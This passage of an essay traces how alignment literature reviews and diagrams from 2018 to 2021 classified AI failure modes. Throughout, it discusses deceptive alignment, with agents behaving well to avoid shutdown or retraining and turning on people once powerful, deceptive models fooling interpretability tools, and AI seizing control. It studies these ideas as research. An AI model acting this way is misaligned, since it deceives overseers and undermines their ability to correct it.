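The score of 2 for power-seeking is slightly generous and is based mostly on the same passage. Larks attributed the algorithms' behaviour to "the fundamental drives" without explaining them. Elsewhere he discussed a method that discourages irreversible damage by making an agent consider many randomly chosen goals, and said this might lead towards "Universal Drives, as something many utility functions will have in common". Together, the two passages contain the main idea of instrumental convergence.

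The 1 for deceptive alignment comes from an objection Larks raised himself. A DeepMind team led by Jonathan Uesato had proposed looking for catastrophic failures in earlier versions of an agent, where they are easier to find, and using them to predict how the later version might fail. Larks thought this would work poorly if greater capability brought new kinds of failure, "e.g. the Treacherous Turn we are worried about". Everitt and colleagues had not raised this objection when they described a proposal to test agents continuously. Larks made it in one sentence, and his "we" suggests he expected readers to share the worry.

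These passages are hard to find together. "What failure looks like" is under OpenAI with the tag "Forecasting", "Risks from Learned Optimization" is under MIRI with "Agent Foundations", and the DeepMind paper is tagged "ML_safety". To learn what the field thought about deceptive AI, a reader would have to look under three organisations and three tags, and would need to know some of the answer already to choose the right ones.

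The higher scores in 2019 are weak evidence that Larks had become more worried. Without Christiano's post, the deception score would have stayed at 1. Larks treated the treacherous turn as a familiar idea in 2019, and he had probably known about it in 2018, when nothing he reviewed prompted him to mention it.

### Papers and forum posts

In 2018 and 2019, Larks said he preferred papers to outreach, but he also reviewed many forum and blog posts. Among them was Christiano's post, which provided most of the 2019 edition's coverage of deception and power-seeking. He even ended his summary of a Vox article with his usual compliment, "Overall I thought this was an excellent paper."

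Larks may still have given posts less credit. In 2018 he wrote that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" that year apart from the four posts he had just discussed. One was Embedded Agency, a series by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski on how to reason about agents that are part of the world they act in. Larks found it very intuitive, but thought little of it would be new to anyone who had worked through MIRI's earlier, less accessible writing. He may have discounted the series for that reason and not because of where it appeared.

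The yearly window probably mattered more than the distinction between papers and posts. Ó hÉigeartaigh explained that CSER hired its first postdoctoral researcher in autumn 2015 and most of the others in mid-2016, and that most of its papers then went through peer review at journals. An organisation like that can look idle for two years, whereas Christiano's post went into the review for the year he wrote it.

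### The case for and against the format

The main strength of the series is that one person asked the same question every year, so it could show changes that a one-off survey could not. The reviews summarised nine GCRI publications in 2018 and three in 2019, while GCRI's spending rose from $140,000 to $250,000. Larks noticed the drop and still planned to donate, in case it was only a matter of timing, but said he would want to see more the next year.

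Larks was also willing to make judgments, and readers valued that. *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* praised him for using the summaries to develop coherent theses about where research was going and where donors might give, which its author considered much harder than summarising. The EA Forum gave the 2018 edition a prize, partly because Larks disclosed his connections and hid his conclusions. Rohin Shah said the 2020 edition showed how much work his own newsletter didn't cover.

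Larks donated his own money and had no financial ties to most of the organisations, but his independence had limits. He showed drafts to many of the organisations before publishing. After the 2018 edition appeared, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research groups, asked him to remove the section about it. He reluctantly agreed and withdrew any suggestion that it might be a good place to donate. In 2019 he declined to evaluate two funders because of conflicts of interest.

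Relying on one reader also had drawbacks. In 2018 Larks described the Foundational Research Institute, which works on preventing extreme suffering, as having been "rather negative utilitarian", meaning roughly that it prioritized reducing suffering over creating happiness. Kaj Sotala, who worked there, replied that this was only the most extreme of several views among its staff. Larks used the broader term "suffering-focused" the next year, though he still called the outlook misguided. In 2019 he reviewed the same post by the researcher Wei Dai twice in one section, apparently without noticing. An editor would have caught the repetition, but would probably have needed to read the paper to notice the missing account of deceptive alignment.

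The lack of a taxonomy was easier to fix. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a later overview that lists Larks's reviews among its predecessors, also goes group by group, but its summary table has a column for the problem each group works on. The entry for a project called Truthful AI is "Deception". A similar column in Larks's reviews would have let readers see which problems had several organisations working on them and which had none.

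The 2021 edition appears to have been the last. Larks later explained on the EA Forum that the reviews had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" and that he had never been sure how many people they helped. The reviews got a lot of upvotes, but so did posts that took much less effort, and he had little other feedback. Another user offered to pay him for the old reviews or to commission new ones for 2022 and 2023.

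## The Alignment Newsletter's categories and the 2018–19 review

Unlike Larks's reviews, Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter had topic headings. It began at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, where Shah was a PhD student. Someone at a seminar there suggested that members save each other time by taking turns finding and sharing new papers. Shah already had a system for doing this, so he volunteered to do it all himself. He wrote the newsletter only for CHAI for a little under two months before making it public.

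By the fourth internal issue he couldn't summarise every link, so he sent some out without summaries. He also did more categorising, which "seemed important". In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* he wrote that the categories also helped to break up a giant wall of text.

### The spreadsheet behind the email

Shah asked readers to think of him as someone who maintains "a giant spreadsheet of alignment-related papers" and incidentally emails out the changes every week. A script generated the email from the spreadsheet. Each row holds one paper or post, with columns for its category, authors, summary, Shah's opinion and whether it was a highlight. The spreadsheet has only one category column, so a paper that is relevant to several dangers is normally listed under one topic.

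He recommended the spreadsheet for literature reviews, where a reader could pick the relevant categories and use the summaries to decide what to read in full. Readers could also search it for a paper they had just come across, or for an idea. He thought searching for ideas worked best for non-academic ones, since Google Scholar covers academic ones. He admitted that the categories made intuitive sense to him but might be less useful to others.

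A typical entry has a summary followed by an opinion. In April 2018, for example, Shah summarised a post by Stuart Armstrong about a billionaire who asks an AI how to choose between charities. The AI's answer could lead him to effective altruism or to helping animals. Either would be compatible with his current values, so Armstrong found it unclear what a corrigible AI should do. In his opinion, Shah wrote that the post seemed to misunderstand Christiano's version of corrigibility, which also concerns the motives behind an AI's choices.

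Shah said the opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature, because people tend to think well of their own papers and an outsider can correct for that. But he kept his strong critiques in a private version for CHAI and removed them from the public one, because he expected that talking to a paper's authors would improve his view of it about nine times in ten, and because he didn't want to alienate people. So the lack of harsh criticism in the public newsletter is poor evidence that Shah agreed with what he summarised.

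The spreadsheet also had no content from before 2018, and Shah often left out good work on agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are and how they should reason) because he found it hard to understand. Richard Ngo began contributing summaries in September 2018, and Dan Hendrycks joined soon after to cover robustness and uncertainty. One commenter on the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* saw significant value in an open, exhaustive database of safety research, but wasn't sure Shah was the best person to maintain it as the field grew.

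### Who read it

Shah relied on jargon and intuitions that he didn't explain, so he was surprised that people outside the field subscribed. He picked 25 subscribers at random and looked them up. Four belonged to the community worried about existential risk, and two were AI researchers sympathetic to it. Six were researchers with no publicly obvious interest in the subject, and five he couldn't easily find. The rest were students, people at AI startups and people with a general interest.

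Apart from one colleague, readers commented on the content only about once every three or four weeks. Each issue took Shah around 15 hours. He guessed that he had spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter over the first year, and that he would have spent about half of them reading and summarising papers anyway.

Because nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, Shah considered whether it might cause an information cascade, in which people adopt a belief from one source and then grow more confident because everyone around them holds it too. He wasn't very worried, since the newsletter contained too much for any single idea to spread that way. The main exception would be a big idea that he often repeated, and his best example was his "general opposition to the Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm of AI safety". This is roughly the tradition, associated with Bostrom and MIRI co-founder Eliezer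 Yudkowsky, that starts from a single powerful agent maximising a fixed goal. The treacherous turn belongs to that tradition, so the newsletter's editor was sceptical of the framework in which people had usually discussed deception.

### The headings in 2018 and afterwards

In mid-April 2018 the newsletter opened with highlights and then sorted everything as follows.

| Group | Headings within it |
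|---|---|
| Technical AI alignment | Problems; Iterated distillation and amplification; Agent foundations; Reward learning theory; Handling groups of agents; Interpretability |
| Near-term concerns | Adversarial examples |
| AI strategy and policy | None |
| AI capabilities | Reinforcement learning; Deep learning |
| News | None |

These categories are mostly fields of research and proposed methods. "Problems" contained a single item, Christiano's explanation of what he meant by alignment. "Iterated distillation and amplification", named after Christiano's proposal for training a capable system in small steps, included Armstrong's post about the billionaire and a post by Wei Dai on whether an AI can learn corrigibility safely. That made sense to insiders, who were arguing about whether Christiano's method would produce a corrigible AI, but someone looking for work on systems that resist correction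 would have had no reason to look there.

Each weekly issue covered only what had come out that week, so a missing heading in one issue proves little, but some changes are visible over time. "Other progress in AI" replaced "AI capabilities" as a section heading, which a reader praised in a comment on the 2019 retrospective. In April 2018 the newsletter treated adversarial examples, such as the altered images that Everitt and colleagues had put under security, as a near-term concern. By January 2020 Shah discussed them under robustness, in the technical part of his yearly review.

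Titles give a longer record. Shah (2018), in *Alignment Newsletter*, collected all 173 issues on one page of LessWrong. The early ones have only a number and sometimes a date, but from issue 54 onwards nearly every title describes the lead item. Of those 120 titles, these come closest to the failure modes in question:

| Issue | Date | Subject in the title |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | Spring 2019 | Boxing an AI system "to keep it unambitious" |
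| 58 | Mid-2019 | Mesa optimization |
| 67 | Second half of 2019 | Environments for studying inner alignment failures |
| 78 | December 2019 | Formalizing power and instrumental convergence |
| 107 | July 2020 | The convergent instrumental subgoals of goal-directed agents |
| 165 | Second half of 2021 | When large models are more likely to lie |
| 170 | Late 2021 | The argument for risk from power-seeking AI |

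Mesa optimization appeared in the titles very soon after Hubinger and colleagues published their paper in June 2019. Power-seeking appears in some form four times, but the phrase itself first appears in issue 170. No title contains "deception" or "deceptive". The closest is the one about lying, but a language model can make a false statement without being deceptive in the sense used here.

However, the newsletter's titles don't necessarily reflect its categories. The title of issue 78 joins the formal work on power to Larks's charity comparison, two subjects that don't belong in the same category. A title shows what Shah wanted to highlight for subscribers that week, and he could highlight an idea without creating a topic for it. His yearly review is better evidence of his categories because he had to arrange everything at once.

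### How Shah arranged the 2018–19 review

Shah published *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* in late January 2020. He had perhaps 500 articles to select from and linked to more than 300 of them, mostly from 2019. The long version has about 8,300 words and the summary about 1,600. The summary has fourteen topics:

- basic analysis of AI risk
- agency and optimization
- value learning
- robustness
- scaling to superhuman abilities
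- universality
- interpretability
- impact regularization
- causal modeling
- oracles
- decision theory
- forecasting
- AI progress
- field building

Unlike Larks, Shah did not name authors or organisations, and he suggested that readers use this as a chance to judge the arguments on their merits rather than on trust in the author. By default he described each article in a way its author would accept, and he put his own opinions in italics. A passage about deception in the review is therefore good evidence that someone in the field was making the point, but weaker evidence that Shah believed it.

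He explained that the material was a graph, with posts as points and lines between closely related ones. An article has to be read in some order, so he chose the order that brought out the connections he found most salient. He warned that this order was "very much not a reflection" of what he thought most important. He also found AI safety work hard to cluster, and advised readers of the long version not to pay too much attention to the hierarchy.

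BoMAI fitted none of Shah's sections, so he mentioned it at the end of the technical part. It is a theoretical agent that cares about reward only until the end of an episode, which it spends in a box that no information can leave. A human in the box with it can carry useful information out afterwards. Shah described BoMAI as a system that does not seek power, because anything it gained outside the box would come too late to matter to it. It would clearly have fitted under a heading for power-seeking.

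Shah said he had barely touched on interpretability, uncertainty estimation, adversarial examples and assured autonomy, mainly because he hadn't followed those fields. He mostly left out papers whose contribution was a better score on some metric, since there isn't much to say about them in a yearly review. He didn't follow decision theory closely either, and listed posts instead of summarizing them. Interpretability and adversarial examples still have their own headings, but the passages under them are short. The short interpretability section matters for the review's coverage of deception, which Shah discusses partly there.

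### From corrigibility to deceptive models

The review's longest series of connected topics is in the middle. Shah begins with robustness but soon narrows his focus to intent alignment, because humans make mistakes and requiring an AI never to make any seems too demanding. One way for an AI to be intent aligned is to be corrigible, which he defines more broadly than Everitt and colleagues had. By his definition, a corrigible AI asks when it is uncertain, learns people's preferences, shuts down on request and "is not trying to deceive us".

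Shah wanted a guarantee that corrigibility would never fail, but ordinary machine learning gives good behaviour only on average. One proposal was to train an adversary to find situations in which the agent would behave incorrigibly, and then train the agent to behave corrigibly in them. Ideally the adversary would be more capable than the agent, since otherwise it would miss some of these situations. That requires a method of supervision that still works when the systems are smarter than people.

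Shah discusses two main candidates, iterated amplification and debate, which Carroll had also covered. In iterated amplification, developers first make a system more capable but slower, for example by having it answer a hard question in many small parts. They then train a faster system to do the same thing, and repeat the process. Both methods aim at the answer that an enormous tree of people would reach if each person worked on one small piece.

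Such a tree can supervise an agent properly only if it knows whatever the agent knows, a property called universality. Interpretability, or looking inside the agent, would help with this. Shah thought interpretability tools probably couldn't cope with a model that was already deceptive, since it could work out how to fool them. They might still prevent deception from arising, which he hoped would be easier.

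The discussion starts with an AI that isn't trying to deceive anyone. A deceptive AI appears at least eight headings later, and none of the headings is about deception. A deceptively aligned system would be an extreme case of good average behaviour with a terrible exception, which makes it an excellent reason to want an adversary at all. Shah comes near this point when he reports critics' view that the product of machine learning could itself be adversarial, but he doesn't develop it.

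### Scoring the review

The passages on deception and power-seeking are scattered across the long version:

| Heading | Deception | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | | Agents with random goals tend to seek control over their future |
| Arguments for AI risk | Influence-seeking agents fail catastrophically later | The same agents |
| Mesa optimization | An agent behaves well because people would otherwise shut it down | It may turn on people once it has enough power |
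| Human models | An AI may aim to agree with human judgment during a test | |
| Corrigibility | Not deceiving people is part of the definition | An aligned AI may still take control |
| Debate | One system can reveal the other's lies | |
| Interpretability | Deceptive models could fool the tools | |
| What is impact, anyway? | | Power as something to penalise |

Most of the newsletter's coverage of deception is in the mesa-optimization passage. Shah wrote that an influence-seeking agent would at first do what people want, since they would otherwise shut it down, but might turn against them after gaining enough power. That sentence earns a 2 on deceptive alignment because it explains why the agent would behave well and when that reason would stop applying. It is less detailed than the account by Hubinger and colleagues, because it mentions shutdown but not retraining and leaves out what the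 agent must understand about its situation. It still goes further than Larks's summary of the same paper.

The same kind of agent appears earlier, under "Arguments for AI risk", where Shah summarized the second half of "What failure looks like". He reported only that training might accidentally produce agents that seek influence, and that these could fail catastrophically once they were capable enough. He did not explain why they would wait, so the summary on its own scores a 1 for deception.

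The passage on human models, part of a discussion of how to learn values, lists unfortunate effects of building a model of people into an AI. One is that agreement with human judgment stops being a useful test, because the AI may be using its model to work out what people want to see and, in the short term, giving them that. This is the main point of the treacherous turn.

Shah split the explanation of power-seeking between the beginning and the later part of the technical discussion. Under goal-directedness, he described research on what an agent with a random goal would tend to do. The research used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. The results suggested that the agent would seek control over its own future. Shah added that one might infer from this that it would try to take control from people.

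Power comes up again under impact regularization, which means penalising an AI for changing the world too much. One method, attainable utility preservation, measures changes in how well an agent could achieve a set of goals. If instrumental convergence holds, a gain in power should change the agent's ability to achieve many of those goals at once. Shah reported the hope that researchers could formalise power and use this method to penalise it, without having to specify what people want. The article at the start describes the problem, and the one near the end describes a possible remedy. Value learning, robustness and oversight come in between.

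Shah's section on corrigibility includes a case that most accounts of power-seeking leave out. An AI might correctly infer what people truly want and take control from them anyway, to expand faster or make them safer. Shah counted that AI as aligned but not corrigible, so a heading such as "misaligned power-seeking" would have excluded it.

The short version covers much less.

| Failure mode | Long version | Short version |
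|---|---|---|
| Resistance to shutdown | 3 | 1 |
| Power-seeking as a whole | 2 | 1 |
| Deception | 2 | 1 |
| Deceptive alignment | 2 | 0 |

Resistance to shutdown gets a 3 in the long version because corrigibility has its own heading. The 1 for deception in the short version is generous, since it is based on a remark that debate should give systems an incentive to be honest. The short version introduces mesa optimization and says that the inner optimization must be aligned too, but it omits the long version's agent that bides its time.

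Shah planned to send the short version to newsletter subscribers as that week's issue, so anyone who read only the email would have missed deceptive alignment. He had warned that the summary was meant only to give a sense of the topics. He kept nearly all the main topics when he cut the text to a fifth of its length, but deception mostly disappeared because it had no heading of its own and came up only in sentences within other topics.

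### Arguments about whether AI is dangerous

Shah gave more room than Everitt and colleagues had to disputes over the premises of the case for AI risk, and put them first.

In the traditional argument, someone can exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences by offering it a series of trades, called a Dutch book, that it accepts one by one and that leave it poorer. A powerful AI wouldn't let this happen, so it should act as though it maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probability. According to the argument, such an AI is very likely to be dangerous because it would pursue its goal single-mindedly.

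The weak step in the argument is from having a utility function to having goals. Shah reported that AI systems need not have utility functions except in a vacuous sense. Almost any behaviour, even that of a machine that does nothing of interest, maximises some function chosen afterwards. He thought the case for expecting goal-directed AI rested instead on intuitions and conceptual arguments, which he still considered quite strong.

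*Comprehensive AI Services* posed another challenge. It describes a model in which many specialised services do the work that people had imagined a single general agent doing, and it resembles an objection by Eric Drexler that Everitt and colleagues had reported. Critics replied that one integrated system would eventually outperform a collection of parts. Defenders answered that services can coordinate, and one of them compared the criticism to old fears that capitalist firms would grow without limit. Shah noted that people would not necessarily be safe even if the model is right. The traditional risks become less likely, but risks that emerge as services interact may become greater.

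Under "Arguments against AI risk" he collected reasons to expect things to go well by default. In four conversations, people who had engaged with the subject said they found the traditional arguments unconvincing, thought sudden jumps in capability unlikely, and hoped for "warning shots", failures serious enough to alert the machine learning community but small enough to survive. One post listed general rules of thumb for doubting claims of catastrophe. In another, the writer asked why the complexity and fragility of human values should imply a high risk. A talk compared AI to electricity, which mattered enormously, but which someone could probably have done little to make safe before it was commonplace.

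If the systems most likely to cause a catastrophe also behave well until they are powerful, warning shots, the small failures that would alert people, may never come. Someone who expects warning shots could reply that systems won't become good at deception overnight, and that an early, clumsy attempt would be an excellent warning. Much of the disagreement about deception is about which of these is more likely. Shah included material for both sides but didn't connect it. He put warning shots under the arguments against AI risk and the patient agent under mesa optimization.

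Shah identified one argument on which he thought the AI safety community generally agreed. The argument is that superhuman agents need not treat humans well, just as humans need not treat gorillas well, and that people should have a good technical reason to expect good treatment but do not yet have one. This is the review's most direct statement about what the field believed. The argument does not depend on deception or instrumental convergence, so researchers could accept it while disagreeing about how an AI would cause harm. Shah found it unclear how an outsider should react to the variety of arguments, which might mean that there are many sources of risk or that the people worried about AI risk can't agree on any of them.

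### Where articles accumulated

The headings are a reasonable guide to what people were writing about. Value learning has six subheadings, more than most topics, and value specification had similarly been the largest cluster for Everitt and colleagues. Methods for supervising superhuman systems also take up a lot of space. Some are very specific, such as quantilization, which has its own subheading and improves a policy by choosing at random among its best actions.

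Suppose the original policy has at most a 1% chance of failure. Restricting it to its top fifth of actions makes each of those actions five times as likely, so if all the dangerous actions are in the top fifth, the chance of failure could rise to 5%. A second restriction raises this upper bound to 25%, and a third raises it to 125%, which guarantees nothing. Shah included this calculation to show that repeating the restriction is unsafe.

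The fact that quantilization had a heading and deceptive alignment did not doesn't mean that the field worried more about quantilization. A method comes with a name and a definition, so researchers can write a follow-up that tests or extends it. A danger is harder to build on until someone defines it precisely. Mesa optimization got its heading after a long paper had defined it. Shah thought the definition was useful because it specifies a mechanism, which helps researchers propose solutions and experiments. He also recorded a dispute about that definition. Some people wanted to drop optimization from it and talk about systems whose capabilities carry over to new situations while their objectives don't. If their view had prevailed, the same danger might have been listed under robustness.

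Shah's first-person remarks are better evidence of his priorities. He wrote that solving adversarial training alone, so that developers could find the situations in which an agent would be incorrigible, would achieve a lot of the value of the wider amplification agenda. He rejected the claim that corrigibility is unnatural for machine learning to find. In the section on value learning, he denied that researchers must solve all the core pieces of one ambitious agenda before anyone builds powerful AI. Although value learning has more subheadings, these remarks suggest he put more hope in checking whether systems stay under human control than in writing down human values.

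In April 2021, Shah wrote in *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* that he had become more opinionated about what alignment researchers needed to know and now selected articles partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding. He was summarising fewer items at greater length, even though the field was producing more. He told the newsletter's 2,443 subscribers that it was no longer as good a source for an overview of the field.

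He also told them not to treat it as an evaluation of people's work, because incremental progress on a known problem, such as learning from human feedback, could be very important to the world and still not be worth a researcher's time to read. A topic that appeared less often after 2019 may have lost researchers, stopped producing surprises, or stopped interesting Shah. In 2022, after a long gap, he said in the notes to the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* that he had been a bit tired of writing the newsletter and couldn't realistically promise a weekly issue. By May of that year, it had more than 2,600 subscribers, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page.

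## Diagrams of intent alignment, 2019 and 2020

Paul Christiano's tree diagram of AI alignment, which others later revised, is a slide from a talk he gave at EA Global 2019, a conference of the effective altruism movement. He posted it on 13 October as *AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019), to show how intent alignment fits into "making AI go well" and how his own research fits into intent alignment. Each box is part of the job in the box above it, so the hierarchy is essential to the diagram, whereas Shah told readers not to pay much attention to the hierarchy in his yearly review. Christiano highlighted the boxes where he spent most of his time, and the tree is most detailed around them.

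### The splits in Christiano's tree

This outline describes the tree in words, based on Shah's comment on the post and a later account by Jack Koch, who drew his own version.

- Make AI go well
  - Make AI competent
  - Make AI aligned
    - Pay the alignment tax
    - Reduce the alignment tax
      - Advance algorithms that are easy to align
      - Make existing algorithms alignable
        - Planning
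        - Deduction
        - Learning
          - Outer alignment
            - Learn from a teacher (imitate, use feedback, or infer preferences)
            - Go beyond the teacher (extrapolate, infer robust preferences, or build a better teacher)
          - Inner alignment (adversarial training, transparency, verification)
  - Cope with the impacts of AI

The first split separates an AI's motives, its competence, and its impact on society. A pharmacy's AI lacks competence if it misreads a prescription, and is misaligned if it knowingly swaps in a more profitable drug. If pharmacists lose their jobs because every pharmacy buys an excellent AI, that is an impact society has to cope with.

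Shah broadly agreed with this split in his comment. He thought the main technical problem was to build powerful systems with the right motivation. He hoped such systems would check with people before doing anything unusual and irreversible, which would make the reliability of their other abilities matter less. His argument depends heavily on this hope. A well-meaning AI researcher could build a dangerous AI without realising it, and so could a well-meaning AI that does research. Christiano's tree puts this risk under competence, which Koch passed over quickly because most AI research already tries to make systems more capable. Koch also thought that work on competence arguably adds to existential risk, since a system needs to be capable to cause a catastrophe.

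Alignment then divides according to what people do about the alignment tax, which is whatever developers give up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. LessWrong's entry *Alignment tax* describes two extremes. If an aligned system performs just as well as an unaligned one, there is no tax and no reason to deploy the unaligned one. If aligning a system destroys all its performance, developers must choose between an unaligned system and none. According to the entry, the actual tax is probably somewhere between these extremes.

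Suppose an aligned coding assistant costs a fifth more to run than an unaligned one. If governments get every company to use it anyway, the companies pay this alignment tax. If researchers bring the extra cost down to 1%, they reduce the tax. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry, researchers can reduce it by speeding up progress on algorithms that are already alignable, or by making existing algorithms easier to align.

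Christiano cares about the tax because he wants aligned AI to be competitive with unaligned AI. Bergal (2019), summarising a conversation with him, contrasted this with what she called MIRI's less ambitious goal of building one narrow aligned AI without destroying the world. A developer with no close rivals could accept a large tax, so these two branches matter most to someone who expects competition.

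Shah noticed that the tree applies the tax only to alignment. He guessed that it was left out of the branch on impacts for lack of space, since handling impacts will also take extra work. He also said that one piece of policy work can belong in two places. Concerns about publishing GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator, had given researchers a chance to develop ways of detecting synthetic text, which he counted as paying a technical tax. They had also helped people coordinate on when not to release a model, which he counted as handling impacts.

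The tree first depends on the kind of AI at its fourth level, where it divides algorithms into planning, deduction and learning. A planner can be misaligned if it judges actions by a standard its designers don't share, or if it uses a faulty decision theory. Deduction puzzled Koch, because if a system reasons validly from axioms to a conclusion we dislike, the problem seemed to him to be our choice of axioms or rules. He suspected that Christiano had meant induction, since Christiano had written the post about malign hypotheses in the universal distribution.

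Shah replied that he was fairly confident Christiano did mean deduction. He argued that a bad choice of axioms is still a problem, just as a bad reward function is when an agent maximises it perfectly. He thought a program that only proves theorems is probably safe whether or not anyone has aligned it, because it takes no high-impact actions. In his comment on the original post, Shah had been less sure that the upper levels of the tree would suit powerful deductive systems, and wanted more concrete models of how such systems might work, along the lines of "Risks from Learned Optimization".

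Christiano concentrated on learning, which he split into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is easier when a teacher understands the task. Learning from the teacher's feedback or inferring the teacher's preferences tends to need less data than copying the teacher. Koch doubted that copying the teacher and inferring preferences were separate, because as far as he knew most "imitation learning" infers the teacher's goal.

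The harder case is a system that makes decisions no teacher could make or evaluate. Koch thought the least hopeful approach was to let it extrapolate from what a teacher had shown it, because machine learning systems were known to perform badly in situations very different from their training. Inferring what people truly want is complicated by human irrationality, a problem Everitt and colleagues had raised. The remaining approach, which includes Christiano's own work on amplification, is to build a better teacher.

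Debate belongs there too. Koch compared it with amplification by dividing the work among an answerer, a questioner who breaks the question into smaller ones, and a judge who checks the result. In amplification, a human starts out as both questioner and judge. In debate, developers train the answerer and the questioner against each other, and the human only judges. This could be an advantage if finding the right sub-questions is too hard for people.

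### A maze agent's path through the tree

Koch's example of a failure is a variant of the red-door maze from "Risks from Learned Optimization". In Koch's version, a red arrow marks the exit in every training maze but is somewhere else in the test mazes, so an agent that learned to follow arrows ignores the exit.

This agent navigates new mazes competently, but it isn't intent aligned, because it is trying to reach something its developers don't care about. They could have trained it on mazes with arrows in random places, and the cost of making those mazes is an alignment tax. A company can pay the tax by funding the mazes, and a researcher can reduce it by finding a cheaper way to get the same result.

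At the fourth level, the agent is classed under learning because training gave it the wrong goal. However, Koch suggested that such an agent might have learned to search possible routes. It would then be a planner that judges its plans by the wrong standard, which is one way planning can fail. Learning is still the better category, since nobody wrote that standard by hand and developers would correct it through how they train and inspect the agent.

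The reward went to agents that reached the end of the maze, as the developers intended, so outer alignment holds and inner alignment fails. The tree lists only methods below inner alignment. For this agent, adversarial training would mean finding mazes in which it goes wrong, and one maze with a misplaced arrow is enough to reveal the problem. Transparency tools might reveal that the agent is tracking arrows, and verification would mean proving that it behaves properly across a range of mazes. Bergal reported that Christiano was more optimistic than MIRI about verification and interpretability for this purpose.

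The agent might still want arrows but know that its developers will retrain it if it doesn't go to the exit. It would then walk to the exit of every maze, including those with misplaced arrows, until nobody could retrain it. This deceptively aligned agent follows the same path through the tree to the same box, but a misplaced arrow no longer reveals its goal.

### Hubinger's revision

Evan Hubinger, first author of "Risks from Learned Optimization", had seen a lot of confusion about how to define outer and inner alignment. On 9 November 2020 he posted *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (Hubinger, 2020), with a tree in which the arrows are implications. If people solve all the problems directly below a given problem, they have solved that one too:

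- inner alignment → objective robustness
- outer alignment and objective robustness → intent alignment
- intent alignment and capability robustness → alignment

The new terms depend on what Hubinger called the behavioural objective, which is the goal an agent appears to pursue based on its behaviour. An agent has objective robustness if perfect pursuit of that goal would still be acceptable by the standard of its training objective. It has capability robustness if it pursues the goal well even in situations unlike its training. "Alignment" at the top of the diagram is stricter than intent alignment, because an aligned agent takes no action that people would judge to be bad or dangerous. Hubinger therefore included competence in alignment, which Christiano had treated as separate.

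The arrow-follower always fails at objective robustness. Whether it also fails at inner alignment depends on how it works, since Hubinger reserved that term for mesa-optimizers. If the agent searches through routes to find one that leads to an arrow, it fails at inner alignment. If it has only learned a reflex to turn towards red, inner alignment doesn't apply, but it still ends up in the wrong place. In a comment, Hubinger said he probably wouldn't count a "bag of heuristics" as a mesa-optimizer unless the heuristics guided something like planning. He thought humans probably do count, but not as a central example.

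In his talk, Christiano defined inner alignment as making sure that a system robustly pursues its training objective, whether or not it contains a search. His inner alignment box therefore corresponds to Hubinger's objective robustness.

Readers found several problems with the definitions. One pointed out that Hubinger had defined intent alignment and outer alignment in terms of each other, so he redefined intent alignment in terms of an agent's optimal behaviour. Another asked how strongly an agent has to pursue an objective before we decide whether the objective is aligned. A weak robot whose objective is to win at chess plays good moves, but a stronger one might drug its opponent's tea. Hubinger's implications also require that an agent with good intentions that still causes a disaster lacks capability robustness. The reviewer who thought of the well-meaning AI researcher asked in what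 sense that researcher lacked it, and did not know the answer.

The comment containing a planned Alignment Newsletter summary questioned the split itself. Its writer expected performance to improve smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity, with no clear divide between getting better at a task and getting the objective right. If so, developers might be unable to tell which kind of robustness a failing system lacked. The arrow-follower is an unusually clear case because it is obviously skilled and obviously has the wrong goal.

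Hubinger also drew an equivalent tree with robustness, instead of intent alignment, in the central role. He intended the two trees to be fully compatible, with identical definitions. A failure classed under motives in one is therefore classed under robustness in the other, so the choice of heading is partly a matter of presentation.

### Koch's map and the argument about delegation

Koch drew his map in December 2020 to help other newcomers build a mental picture of the field, and posted it to the Alignment Forum in February 2021. He stressed that it differed only slightly from Christiano's tree. He replaced the inner alignment box with Hubinger's subtree and added boxes for deconfusion research and delegation.

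Deconfusion is MIRI's term for making a concept clear enough that people can think about it without accidentally talking nonsense. Koch put work on embedded agency, Comprehensive AI Services and goal-directedness under deconfusion. He also put mesa-optimization there, although inner alignment has its own place further down the map. This overlap is reasonable, since researchers were still working out what the problem was while proposing ways to solve it. Solving the problems in most of the map's boxes would directly help make AI go well, while deconfusion helps people state those problems properly.

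This concept of delegation, in which people hand responsibility for a task to AI systems, comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), a 2020 report by Andrew Critch and David Krueger. Alignment, as researchers usually define it, concerns one person and one system, which Critch and Krueger call single/single delegation. It isn't clear what it would mean for many systems to be "aligned" with many people who want different things. Successful delegation from one group to another is a somewhat clearer idea, because organisations do this all the time.

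They mainly argued that single/single delegation is not enough to prevent catastrophe, because systems that each serve their own user can do harm through their interactions. For example, fishing companies whose AI systems each do exactly what the owner wants could together wipe out the fish, even though no system has deceived or disobeyed anyone. Koch accepted the argument and made Christiano's alignment branch a special case of delegation.

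Christiano had already replied to a related post by Critch. He agreed that many important problems would remain even with aligned AI, but seemed to doubt that people needed to tackle the many-system case separately before they had solved the simpler one. When Koch asked for more discussion, Shah answered with four points, while making clear that he was not speaking for Christiano:

1. Aligning one system with one person does not guarantee that AI goes well.
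2. It is a crisp technical problem that people can work on in advance, without predicting what governments will do or how attitudes to AI will change.
3. A solution would help with the rest. If people want AI to be fair to many parties, it helps to know how to build a system that aims at the human idea of fairness.
4. Governments, courts, police and antitrust law seem better suited than technical research to what remains.

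Nobody in this exchange claimed that single-system alignment was enough. Shah and Christiano already had a place for the remaining problems in the tree, under coping with the impacts of AI. Shah supported people who worked on them but thought his own advantage lay in technical research. Koch saw the dispute as one about priorities, which seems right, though the fourth point is also a prediction about how well institutions will cope. Shah suspected that Critch would disagree with this point most and wasn't sure why. One possible reason is that courts and regulators are slow, so they may manage disputes between companies run by people but fail when AI systems make most of the decisions.

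Shah's argument for starting with a single system still applies if he is wrong about institutions, because a fishing fleet would be no easier to regulate if its AI systems also weren't trying to do what their owners wanted. But if he is wrong, the "coping with impacts" box in Christiano's tree contains technical problems that the tree doesn't break down.

### Cottier and Shah's diagram of hypotheses

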